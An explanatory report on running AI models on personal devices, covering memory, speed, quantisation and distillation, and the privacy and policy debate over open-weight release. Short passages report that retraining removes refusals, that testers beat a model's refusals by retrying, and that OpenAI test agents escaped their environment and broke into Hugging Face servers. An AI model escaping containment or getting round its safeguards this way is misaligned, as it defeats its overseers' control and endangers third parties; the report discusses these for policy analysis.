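# Highly Capable AI on Personal Devices: Effects on Society and the Difficulty of Governing It

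## What running an AI model on your own device involves

Local AI means running an AI model on a phone, laptop or desktop computer that the user controls, rather than in a company's data centre. The user downloads the model as a file, opens it with a program such as the free llama.cpp, and can then ask it questions offline. The practice spread after Meta published its Llama models and the French company Mistral published its own. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (Dürrmeier and Lerner, 2026) lists the usual reasons for running a model locally: there is no charge per word or cap on use, sensitive data stay private, and the user has full control.

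That control is awkward for governments. Sokhansanj observed in *Local AI Governance* (2025) that most writing on AI policy assumes, often without saying so, that the computers running AI are in data centres where a regulator could find them. This assumption fails when a model runs on someone's own laptop.

### Weights, and what happens when a model answers

The downloaded file consists almost entirely of weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that make up the model. To train the model, a developer starts with random numbers, runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that it gets a little better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens to train the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, roughly six operations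 per parameter per token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put it at 7.2 × 10²³ operations (FLOP) for that model. Several laws use training compute as a threshold.

Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. Generating each token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or about 16 billion operations for the same Llama model. Meta used as much computation to train that model as it would take to generate 45 trillion tokens with it. A person can therefore run a model at home that only a large company could afford to train.

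Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service or a partner's. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are mostly closed.

When someone types a question, the program cuts it into tokens and passes them through a stack of identically structured layers. In each layer, an "attention" step works out which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one, and a second, larger block of weights transforms the result. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again to get the next, repeating this until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. To avoid redoing work, the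 program keeps some intermediate results for every earlier token in memory, in a store called the KV cache. Reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of tokens long, before they give an answer. None of these steps requires contact with the developer.

### Whose machine it is

Cloud AI services such as ChatGPT do the same computation in a data centre, and the user sees only the output sent back over the internet.

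Renting a server falls between cloud and local AI. A person or firm can hire a machine in a data centre, load an open-weight model onto it and run whatever they like. The hosting company does not normally read the prompts, but it knows who is paying and can switch the machine off. Sokhansanj also distinguishes models in data centres from those on home computers, because data-centre models generally need much more money and physical presence, both of which help oversight.

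Apple ships a model of roughly 3 billion parameters that runs on an iPhone 15 Pro. Patel and Singh describe how it handles light tasks such as summaries, while harder requests go to Apple's servers. With this kind of vendor-managed on-device AI, the model runs on the user's phone, but Apple installs it, updates it and decides what apps may do with it. It offers the privacy of local AI for whatever stays on the phone, but because the company controls the model, evidence about local AI does not automatically apply to vendor-managed AI, or the reverse.

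### What fits in memory

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to sit in the computer's memory. The sum is short:

bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs 32 × 16 ÷ 8 = 64 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The strongest gaming graphics card on sale, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page, has 32 GB, so the model does not fit. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs 16 GB and fits.

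Files labelled "4-bit" use about 4.5 bits per weight, for a reason explained below, so 18 GB is a more realistic figure for the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model. The KV cache takes additional memory, which grows with every token of the conversation. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache takes about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at 128,000, which is more than the model's weights take at 16 bits. A very long document can therefore exhaust the memory of a card that holds a 32-billion-parameter model's weights comfortably.

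Anyone may download GLM-5.2, but very few people have the hardware to run it at home. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, released the weights on 16 June 2026 and ranked it the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests. Z.ai gives its size as 744 billion parameters in *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the project's public page, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists 753 billion based on the file itself. At about 750 billion parameters, the model needs 1,500 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 375 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version would fill twelve RTX 5090 graphics cards, leaving almost no room for the cache, and at 575 watts each the cards would draw nearly 7 kilowatts. Much of the 2026 policy debate concerns models of this size, and some of it wrongly assumes that any open-weight model can run on a laptop.

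The boundary is not absolute, because a computer can keep most of the weights in its main memory, which is cheaper than the memory on a graphics card. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes how the company Axel Labs ran a model of 748 billion parameters with one older gaming card and a very large amount of main memory. Even with every weight stored at 4 bits, the model needs at least 374 GB, so the machine is a workstation that a rich enthusiast might own. The example does show that total memory is a better guide to what a machine can run than the number of graphics cards, which can mislead. Meanwhile, the largest downloadable models are becoming harder to run on personal devices. Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) reports an open-weight model of 2.74 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1,370 GB at 4 bits.

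### What sets the speed

A model that fits in a device's memory can still run slowly. For each token, the processor has to read every weight it uses, and it can do the arithmetic much faster than memory can supply the weights. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary desktop processor that performs about a trillion operations per second but receives only about 50 GB per second from main memory. It would need to perform 20 operations on each byte to stay busy, but generating one token with 4-bit weights takes only four, so the processor is idle most of the time.

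Speed therefore has a ceiling that anyone can work out:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The table applies this to five machines, with model weights stored at about 4 bits each. The bandwidth figures come from Patel and Singh for the phone and the data-centre chip, *Pipeline-Native Transformers* for the desktop, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) for the laptop, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* for the graphics card.

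| Machine | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Model | Read per token | Ceiling (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | 77 | 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | 19 |
| Desktop, main memory only | 50 | 32 billion | 16 GB | 3 |
| Laptop with Apple M4 Max | 400 | 70 billion | 38 GB | 10–11 |
| Desktop with RTX 5090 | 1,790 | 32 billion | 16 GB | 112 |
| Data-centre chip (NVIDIA H100) | 3,350 | 8 billion | 4 GB | 838 |

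Real machines fall short of these numbers, and the gap is wider for faster machines. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured a modest data-centre chip at 81% of its peak bandwidth and the H100 at only 27%, because the computer could not send the faster chip its small tasks quickly enough. The RTX 5090 figure is therefore probably more optimistic than the phone figure.

A model too big for memory runs much more slowly because the computer must fetch the part that doesn't fit from storage for every token. Fetching takes far longer than the rest of the work, as *LazyWeights* (2026) found with a 7-billion-parameter model on a small NVIDIA board.

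Ten tokens per second is fine for chat but less so for a reasoning model. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) recorded an average of about 21,300 reasoning tokens per problem when a model with 4 billion parameters worked on competition mathematics. With 2 GB to read per token, the phone in the table would take over nine minutes at best to solve one such problem.

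Data centres reduce the effect of limited memory bandwidth by processing many users' requests in a batch, so the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. A device serving a single user at home has no other users' requests to share each read with.

### Quantisation, distillation and mixture of experts

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. The simplest 4-bit format in llama.cpp divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one shared scale, *s*, for each block. It replaces each weight *w* with the whole number *q* between −8 and 7 that brings *s* × *q* closest to *w*. The scale takes 16 bits per block, which adds the extra half bit per weight mentioned above. Rounding introduces error, and each bit removed roughly doubles the gap between the values a weight can take and quadruples the variance of the error.

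Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, tested thirteen compressed versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The better 4-bit versions were about 70% smaller than the 16-bit original, and their average score over five benchmarks fell only from 69.5 to about 69.2. The most heavily compressed 3-bit version averaged 65.5 and lost more than nine points on school mathematics. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) found larger losses at 4 bits on Apple computers, where compressed versions of another small model scored 1.2 to 3.3 points lower on a knowledge test. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found, much as Kurt did, that compressing reasoning models to 4 bits is nearly lossless with the best methods, but compressing them to 3 bits is risky.

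The method of rounding starts to matter when small models work on hard problems. In tests by Lian and colleagues, plain rounding to 4 bits cut the 4-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics from 76.7% to 50%, while a more careful method left it at 80%. (There were only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points.) They also found that rounding can lengthen a model's working, which accuracy scores don't measure. With the more careful methods, the 4-bit versions of this model wrote 5 to 12% more on average, and some 3-bit versions wrote nearly four times as much. On one benchmark the 4-bit model took 292 seconds against 285 for the original, although it produced each token faster. Even so, 4 bits looks like a good choice for most home users, because a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes the same 16 GB as an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

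Distillation reduces the number of weights a model needs to reach a given level of ability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains some of the large one's abilities. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model that needs several servers. DeepSeek used its outputs to retrain existing models that fit on one graphics card. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored 47% and DeepSeek's distilled version of the same size scored 62%, according to figures collected by the research group Epoch AI. Both models need the same amount of memory, but the distilled one writes out long reasoning before it answers, so part of the gain comes from taking more time.

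Size still limits how much a student model can learn. DeepSeek's distilled model with 14 billion parameters scored only 48% on the same questions. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. Because distillation needs an existing large model to copy from, it cannot put home models ahead of frontier models. It can shorten the lag between a frontier model reaching some level of ability and a model run at home reaching it, which Epoch AI estimated from 2025 data at 6 to 12 months for a single gaming card.

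A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. The large block of weights in each layer is split into many smaller "experts", and a small gate picks which few to use. In most layers, GLM-5.2 has 256 experts and uses eight, plus one that is always on. Each token uses only about 40 billion of the model's roughly 750 billion parameters, so the processor reads 20 GB instead of 375. This makes the model faster, but all the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may use different ones.

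This trade suits home computers because slow memory is cheap. Two models that Alibaba released on the same day in April 2025 allow a fair comparison. Qwen3-32B uses all its weights for every token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B is almost as large but uses only about 3 billion at a time. The first scored 66.8% on GPQA Diamond and the second 62%. On a desktop with no graphics card, the first can generate at most about 3 tokens per second, which is too slow to be useful, and the second about 33, which is usable. Using only some of the weights for each token also makes it possible to run a model with 748 billion parameters on a computer with one gaming card and a lot of main memory. Phones have gained less so far. In August 2026, Patel and Singh saw no mixture-of-experts model that was practical within a phone's 8 GB of memory.

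### What a provider can no longer do

Companies that run cloud AI rely on safeguards, measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Nearly all of them depend on one fact, that each request passes through the company's own computers. Because of it, a provider can:

- log what every customer asks, and look through the record for abuse
- filter requests before they reach the model, and answers before they reach the customer
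- ban an account
- patch the model, so that a trick for getting round its refusals stops working for everyone on the same day
- withdraw the model altogether.

Nobody can do any of this to a private copy. People can keep using an old version after the developer publishes a safer one, and deleting the file from a hosting site doesn't affect copies already downloaded. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the weights before release, mainly a tendency to refuse certain requests, which the owner of the file can change by retraining the model.

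Retraining a small model takes little hardware. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, adapted models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and one of 3 billion, to narrow sorting and labelling tasks, limiting the hardware to a single modest data-centre card. The technique leaves each large grid of weights unchanged and trains two thin grids, whose product the program adds to the large one. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 and thin grids 16 numbers wide, this means adjusting 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. The 3-billion-parameter model gained almost 27 percentage points on questions it had not seen. Retraining can also weaken a model's refusals, since these depend on its weights like any other behaviour, and Sokhansanj lists this kind of retraining among the ways users get round safety restrictions.

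The powers listed above can also harm users. A provider can use logging to spy on them, or withdraw a model from a customer who has built a business on it. Sokhansanj adds that cloud filters often catch legitimate work, such as teaching or political organising. So people who agree on every technical fact above still disagree about whether losing these powers is a problem, and about which control points (places between training and use where someone could enforce a rule) remain.

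Supporters of user-controlled AI argue that privacy, independence and a wider spread of power are worth the loss of supervision. Supporters of restricting release answer that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, so the decision has to come before publication. Others expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever the rules. They want society to strengthen its defences during the preparation window, the time between such an ability appearing in closed models and in downloadable ones. A last group proposes chips that limit what they will run or give cryptographic proof of what they run, known as attestation.

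## The case for AI that its users control

Anyone who uses a cloud AI service has to trust the company that runs it, the governments that can pressure that company, and the security of its servers. Running the model at home removes most of that dependence. Sokhansanj treats this as a question of power, because large technology companies already influence what people see and which problems get political attention, and even their critics have to organise on their platforms. Local AI could weaken that power. The argument has four premises, about privacy, permanence, access and adaptation. Some of them also hold for an open-weight model on a rented server.

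### Privacy

If a conversation never leaves the user's machine, no company can log it, no court can order a company to hand it over, and no thief can take it from a company's servers. Stanley (2025) notes in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* that people may want an AI to search their own emails, photos and private writing but may not want to upload them, whatever the provider's contract promises. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, also cites a security centre that advised the US government to have AI companies share suspicious patterns of user behaviour, which could lead a provider that sees everything its customers ask to inform on them.

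### A copy that nobody can withdraw

A cloud provider can raise its prices, change its terms or withdraw a model, but none of this affects a copy on the user's own disk. Scientists have a further reason to want control of the model, because a provider can alter it between two runs of an experiment. Styler, a linguist at the University of California San Diego, argues that researchers who don't control the model aren't running controlled experiments.

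Five human rights and justice groups acted on this worry in August 2026 by forming a cooperative. *Human Rights Organizations Launch Technology Freedom Cooperative to Protect Critical Data* (2026), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), describes their plan to keep backups of evidence of state violence in several countries, and to run and test AI models on hardware they own together. HRDAG points to a report that Microsoft revoked the account of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the United States sanctioned Khan. That case did not involve AI, but a group that analyzes its data with a cloud model could lose access in the same way. The cooperative is too new to have published results.

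Most people will probably never go to this trouble. Stanley compares AI with email, which anyone can run from their own server, though the vast majority use Gmail or a few similar services because they are easier. Stanley still values the option as a way to leave a provider. It could help even people who never use it, because providers have less room to mistreat customers who can leave.

### Access without a bank card or a connection

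A model downloaded in advance works offline, so people can use it on a plane, in a remote area or during an internet shutdown. The Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents living under authoritarian governments, has taught an exiled Burmese activist to run one for times when a regime restricts the internet.

Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. This is overstated, because the leading chatbots have free versions and the barrier is mainly to the paid ones. There are also ways around it, such as the services recommended in HRF's guide for activists, *AI for Individual Rights*, which resell access to ChatGPT and Claude for bitcoin without requiring an account. Local AI has an entry cost too, because somebody has to buy a computer good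 enough to run the model.

### Adapting the model

Owners can retrain a model for their own language, trade or values. Micah White, a co-founder of Occupy Wall Street, made Outcry, an offline assistant for activists. According to Gadget Review's *Activists Build Their Own AI*, White's team chose Outcry's training material from sources trusted within protest movements. White admits that the assistant is imperfect and asks activists to test it rigorously. In the newsletter micahbornfree, White directs people who want a more intelligent assistant and care less about privacy to a web version.

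Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, argues that this variety benefits society. If every investment firm used the same central model to choose its portfolio, one blind spot could move the whole market, whereas firms with differently trained models would make different mistakes. However, Ahn also expects companies to keep training the core models centrally, which weakens the argument because adapted versions of one base model may well share its blind spots.

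### Dissidents and the Human Rights Foundation

Alex Gladstein, chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), imagines a dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, who has one night to plan a protest and only AI to help her. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her plans. A government could then demand them, or a spy or rogue employee could steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her laptop, her plans stay on it. Gladstein thinks activists have to use AI because the governments they oppose already use it for surveillance and censorship.

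HRF has been acting on this belief since early 2026. HRF's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) traces the decision to the success of OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal agent on a model the user chooses. An agent is an AI assistant that carries out tasks such as building software or contacting people. HRF set up "Agent Camps", three-day courses at which activists learn to use such agents. Gladstein, who helps run the programme, reports that HRF has worked with dozens of prominent advocates in the past year, among them Srdja Popovic of Serbia, Roya Mahboob of Afghanistan and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. He says activists have made online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and tools for communicating when the internet is down. His account makes it believable that agents are useful to small groups, but he gives no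 figures on how many of these tools people still use, or on whether private AI kept anyone safe.

Gladstein also admits that local AI is at an early stage. Anyone can run a small model on a phone, but he says these models are too weak for the agents activists need. He wrote in a June 2026 post that graduates of the camps use a "private" mode that runs in a data centre. HRF was also testing a model on its own equipment, which cost about $4,500, an amount a small organisation could afford. The model could serve a dozen people, and he called it extremely useful for research. HRF's experience therefore supports using open-weight models more strongly than it supports running them on personal devices.

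### Medicine and law

Doctors and lawyers have a duty to keep secrets, which gives them a clear reason not to send data to an outside company. Sokhansanj cites two medical examples: local models that remove patients' identities from radiology reports, and an offline chatbot that helps people manage high blood pressure. Sokhansanj gives no results for either, so the examples show that researchers have found local AI worth building for patients, but not how well it works. Scientists who handle personal data have a similar motive. In Hutson's *Nature* article *Forget ChatGPT*, one user of local models warns that sending identifiable data to a commercial service could break data-protection rules, and that an audit could turn "pretty nasty".

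For law, Sokhansanj describes a danger but no particular deployment. A cloud provider's logs might expose a client's secrets, or even cause the client to lose legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications with a lawyer out of court. A New York judge has since ruled on a similar case, *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to draft possible defence arguments when he knew he was under investigation. The judge held that prosecutors could read the roughly 31 documents that recorded these exchanges. One reason was that Heppner could not have expected confidentiality, since Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company collect what users type and disclose it to third parties, including regulators.

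A model on Heppner's own computer would have removed that reason, but he would probably still have lost. Rakoff held that the claim of privilege failed simply because Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also denied the separate protection for material prepared for a trial, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude.

The law is unsettled. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that Rakoff's ruling left open whether a non-public AI tool would change the analysis, and that it contrasts with a ruling by a federal court in Michigan about a person who used ChatGPT while representing themselves. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that Rakoff's ruling is flawed and threatens the legal help that AI can give. For now, using local AI strengthens a client's argument for confidentiality but does not guarantee it.

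### The industry letter and its signatories

Companies made a commercial version of the case in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July with 25 initial signatories. They argue that open weights let a startup or hospital build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task, keep customers in control of their data, and make suppliers compete. The signatories concede that irrevocable release carries "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers', and that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also ask policymakers to address unlawful copying from closed models through narrower rules rather than general restrictions on distillation.

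Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, writes that Microsoft shepherded the letter and reads it as an attempt to head off US limits on open weights. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 signatories, and many of them make money when people use open-weight models:

- Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run the models, and Dell and Lenovo sell the computers.
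- Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out servers.
- Hugging Face, which Gladstein says Nvidia has acquired, hosts the files.
- Ollama, LM Studio and Atomic Chat make apps for running models at home.
- Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups, which can build on open weights more cheaply.

Staying away could be just as self-interested. TNW's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that the most prominent companies missing at the launch, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from a crackdown. But OpenAI and Google signed within days, although they sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported, while Anthropic did not sign.

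These interests do not make the arguments wrong. But the letter only weakly supports the case for AI on personal devices, because it is about organisations running models on their own infrastructure and does not mention laptops or phones.

### Whether data centres can offer the same secrecy

The private mode that HRF's activists use depends on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read. The user's program can check the chip's attestation, then encrypt the question and send it. The chip decrypts the question inside the sealed area, runs the model there, and encrypts the answer before sending it back. HRF compares this to the messaging service Signal, whose servers pass on messages they cannot read.

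This is a serious objection to the claim that privacy requires local AI, and HRF largely accepts it. Its stated goal is for open-weight models to become the standard, or at least to be widely available in sealed environments of this kind, which can run much larger models than a laptop can.

But the secrecy depends on a sound chip design and on every program that handles the text running inside the seal. In June the server running HRF's agent software was still outside the seal, and Gladstein listed moving it inside as a next step. HRF's guide therefore ranks a local model on a computer with no internet connection as the best choice for privacy, while warning that personal devices cannot match the top cloud models. Users of a sealed data centre also need a connection, and the operator can still cut them off, so sealing removes much of the privacy argument but very little of the argument about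 permanence.

### Seized and infected laptops

Local AI moves users' secrets to their own machines, where police or malware may find them. In Heppner's case, FBI agents took the documents from his home and did not need to ask Anthropic for anything. Encrypting the disk helps if someone steals a laptop that is switched off, but it does little against spyware on a running computer or police who force the owner to give up the password.

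Agents make this worse because they can open files and use accounts. HRF's own guide warns that agents "are not privacy tools" and tells activists to keep sensitive information away from them and preferably run them on a separate device. This advice is hard to reconcile with Gladstein's picture of a dissident who plans a protest with a personal assistant on her laptop without fear of a leak.

The best reply is that local AI makes mass surveillance harder. A government that can compel one AI company may get the conversations of millions of people, including people it did not yet suspect. If those people use local AI instead, the government has to choose its targets and reach their machines one at a time. This helps most of the public, but it does much less for a well-known dissident, who is already a target.

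### Abusers get the same privacy

Privacy that protects dissidents from an AI company's scrutiny also protects criminals and secret police. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards across all three of one country's mobile operators and bypassed a legal requirement for a court order. The system used local models on the premises of the organisation running it, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account involved. Although this was an institution's installation and not a home computer, it had the same independence from the provider that activists want. Sealed data centres share part of the problem, because an operator who cannot read prompts cannot check them for abuse unless the filter also runs inside the sealed area.

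HRF replies that activists gain more than their opponents from an assistant that can do the work of investigators, design agencies and PR firms, because tyrants already have these and dissidents usually don't. This is plausible for writing reports and building websites, but much less convincing for surveillance, where a state has phone records and an activist has nothing comparable to analyse.

Other supporters openly accept that some people will misuse this technology. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* concedes that open AI will empower criminals as well as dissidents, and defends it alongside strong encryption as technology that nobody can dominate. Private AI resembles encryption in letting people keep their knowledge and plans secret, but a capable model can also teach them to do things they could not do before. The strength of the case for private AI therefore depends partly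 on how much dangerous help a private model can give.

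## The case for restricting the release of dangerous models

Many people who value private AI still think that developers should not publish the most dangerous models. They argue that some AI capabilities can do grave harm, and that the most effective safeguards require someone to control access to the model. Because publishing the weights permanently ends that control, they conclude that the decision has to come before release, and that above some level of danger the answer should be "no" or "not yet". The argument applies to models of any size, although in 2026 the dispute has mostly been about models that need a server.

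### Why the decision has to come first

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, set out the middle two steps in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up monitoring, filters and account bans. The model's trained refusals remain, but they hardly slowed AISI's testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, refused some of their hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. AISI concludes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

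Publishing a dangerous model is a much worse mistake than withholding a harmless one, because a developer can publish a withheld model later, losing some months of benefit, but can't undo a release. Access to closed models can still be cut off. In 2026 the US government issued a directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, as the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) notes among its related news. Such an order could not have recalled copies from private disks.

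Developers do misjudge their own models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later admitted that the company had underestimated its models' hacking ability. OpenAI could still tighten its safety requirements in response, because it had the only copies of the models.

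The case for restricting a model's release depends on how much harm that model could do. The fact that a release cannot be undone is not enough by itself, since publishing a chemistry textbook cannot be undone either. AISI also lists benefits of open weights, including safety research that needs them, and does not ask for a ban.

### How dangerous is too dangerous

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected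 deaths, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.3% or a worse pandemic. The estimate is very rough, as Greenblatt says, because it depends on how many competent would-be bioterrorists exist.

Greenblatt values each expected death at $1 million to $10 million, for a total cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open release are that large. He still thinks publication at this level of capability is probably worth it, because open weights help outside researchers work on what he considers a bigger risk, people losing control of very powerful AI. He thinks release becomes clearly worse at higher levels, such as a model that speeds up AI research by half or can copy itself and survive without human help.

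### What Amodei and Brockman want

In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to be tested before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, meaning whether the model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails, but testing would be pointless if it could never stop a release, so in practice he is proposing to restrict some releases. He does not support a ban on open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

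Amodei disagrees mainly with the industry letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite may well be true in biology. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even if everything goes well. He says testing should settle such questions.

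In *The Defender's Window*, a post addressed to companies' security teams on 17 August 2026, Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had begun earlier in the year to release its models' hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders. He warned that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* notes that the post links to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Brockman wants companies to fix their security faster, but he does not ask Z.ai to hold the model back or governments to stop it. His post therefore supports the first step of the argument and OpenAI's own restraint, but not a rule for everyone.

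Both companies make most of their money from closed models, and free models of similar quality take customers from them. In August, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. OpenAI was preparing to go public and, according to The Next Web, defending a valuation of $852 billion. In his post, Brockman recommends OpenAI's products by name, though he adds that competitors have their own. Amodei answers that protection from competition has never been his goal. His opposition to a ban on Chinese models supports this, since a ban would have helped Anthropic directly. But he also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, both of which would hold back the same competitors.

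### Mythos Preview, released to defenders first

Staged release means giving a model to some people before others, or giving the public a more limited version. Anthropic did both with Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not release the model to the public. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software could use it to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. In June it added about 150 organisations, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

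The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which IANS Research's *Anthropic Releases ‘Fable 5’ as Guardrailed Version of Mythos* (2026) describes as built on the same architecture with hard limits added. When a request looks risky, Fable 5 blocks it or passes it to an older model. Vetted organisations can use a version without the limits on hacking, called Mythos 5. A week before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether nine weeks was long enough. This kind of release works only with a closed model, because the filter runs on the company's servers.

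The delay most helped organisations that could fix their own code. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Volunteers who maintain free software had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down.

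That backlog has grown, and finding flaws early helps only if somebody has time to repair them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. The count must miss many fixes, since Mozilla alone had made more than 217 by May, and Anthropic says some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But VulnCheck also found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes since September, which is a poor rate even if the true number of fixes is several times higher.

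### GLM-5.3, delayed by two weeks

Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3, a model whose weights it planned to publish. When it announced the model on 14 August, the company said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened its safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. It gave a few partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

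The reason was that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training, according to Z.ai's page for the released model, *GLM-5.3*. The page has a long table of benchmark scores but no results from the safety assessment, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the two weeks changed anything in the model.

Two weeks also gave defenders very little time. By Anthropic's count, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to fix, and users then have to install the fix. The software industry usually allows 90 days before making a flaw public. Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 flaws by the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. These discoveries help defenders, but they did not depend on the delay.

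Some of the new safeguards screen requests or monitor the model's work, which Z.ai can do only on its own service. The company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after publication. By early September, the model's page showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month and 37 quantised versions. The delay set a precedent and gave Z.ai a chance to cancel the release if the tests went badly, but it otherwise seems to have achieved little.

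### What a limit would mean for home computers

GLM-5.3 is as large as GLM-5.2, so hardly anyone can run it at home. Restricting the release of models like this would not affect today's laptop models, but it would affect later ones through distillation. Anyone who has a large model's weights can distil from it in private, as much as they can afford, whereas a developer who wants to copy a closed model has to send requests to its provider, who may notice and block them. Amodei complains that companies copy closed models on an industrial scale anyway, so keeping a model closed only partly prevents this.

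A limit on large releases should therefore delay, but not prevent, the arrival of models with some dangerous ability on home computers. The length of the delay is unclear. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for a gaming card is based on a period when developers freely published large models to learn from, so the lag might be longer under a limit.

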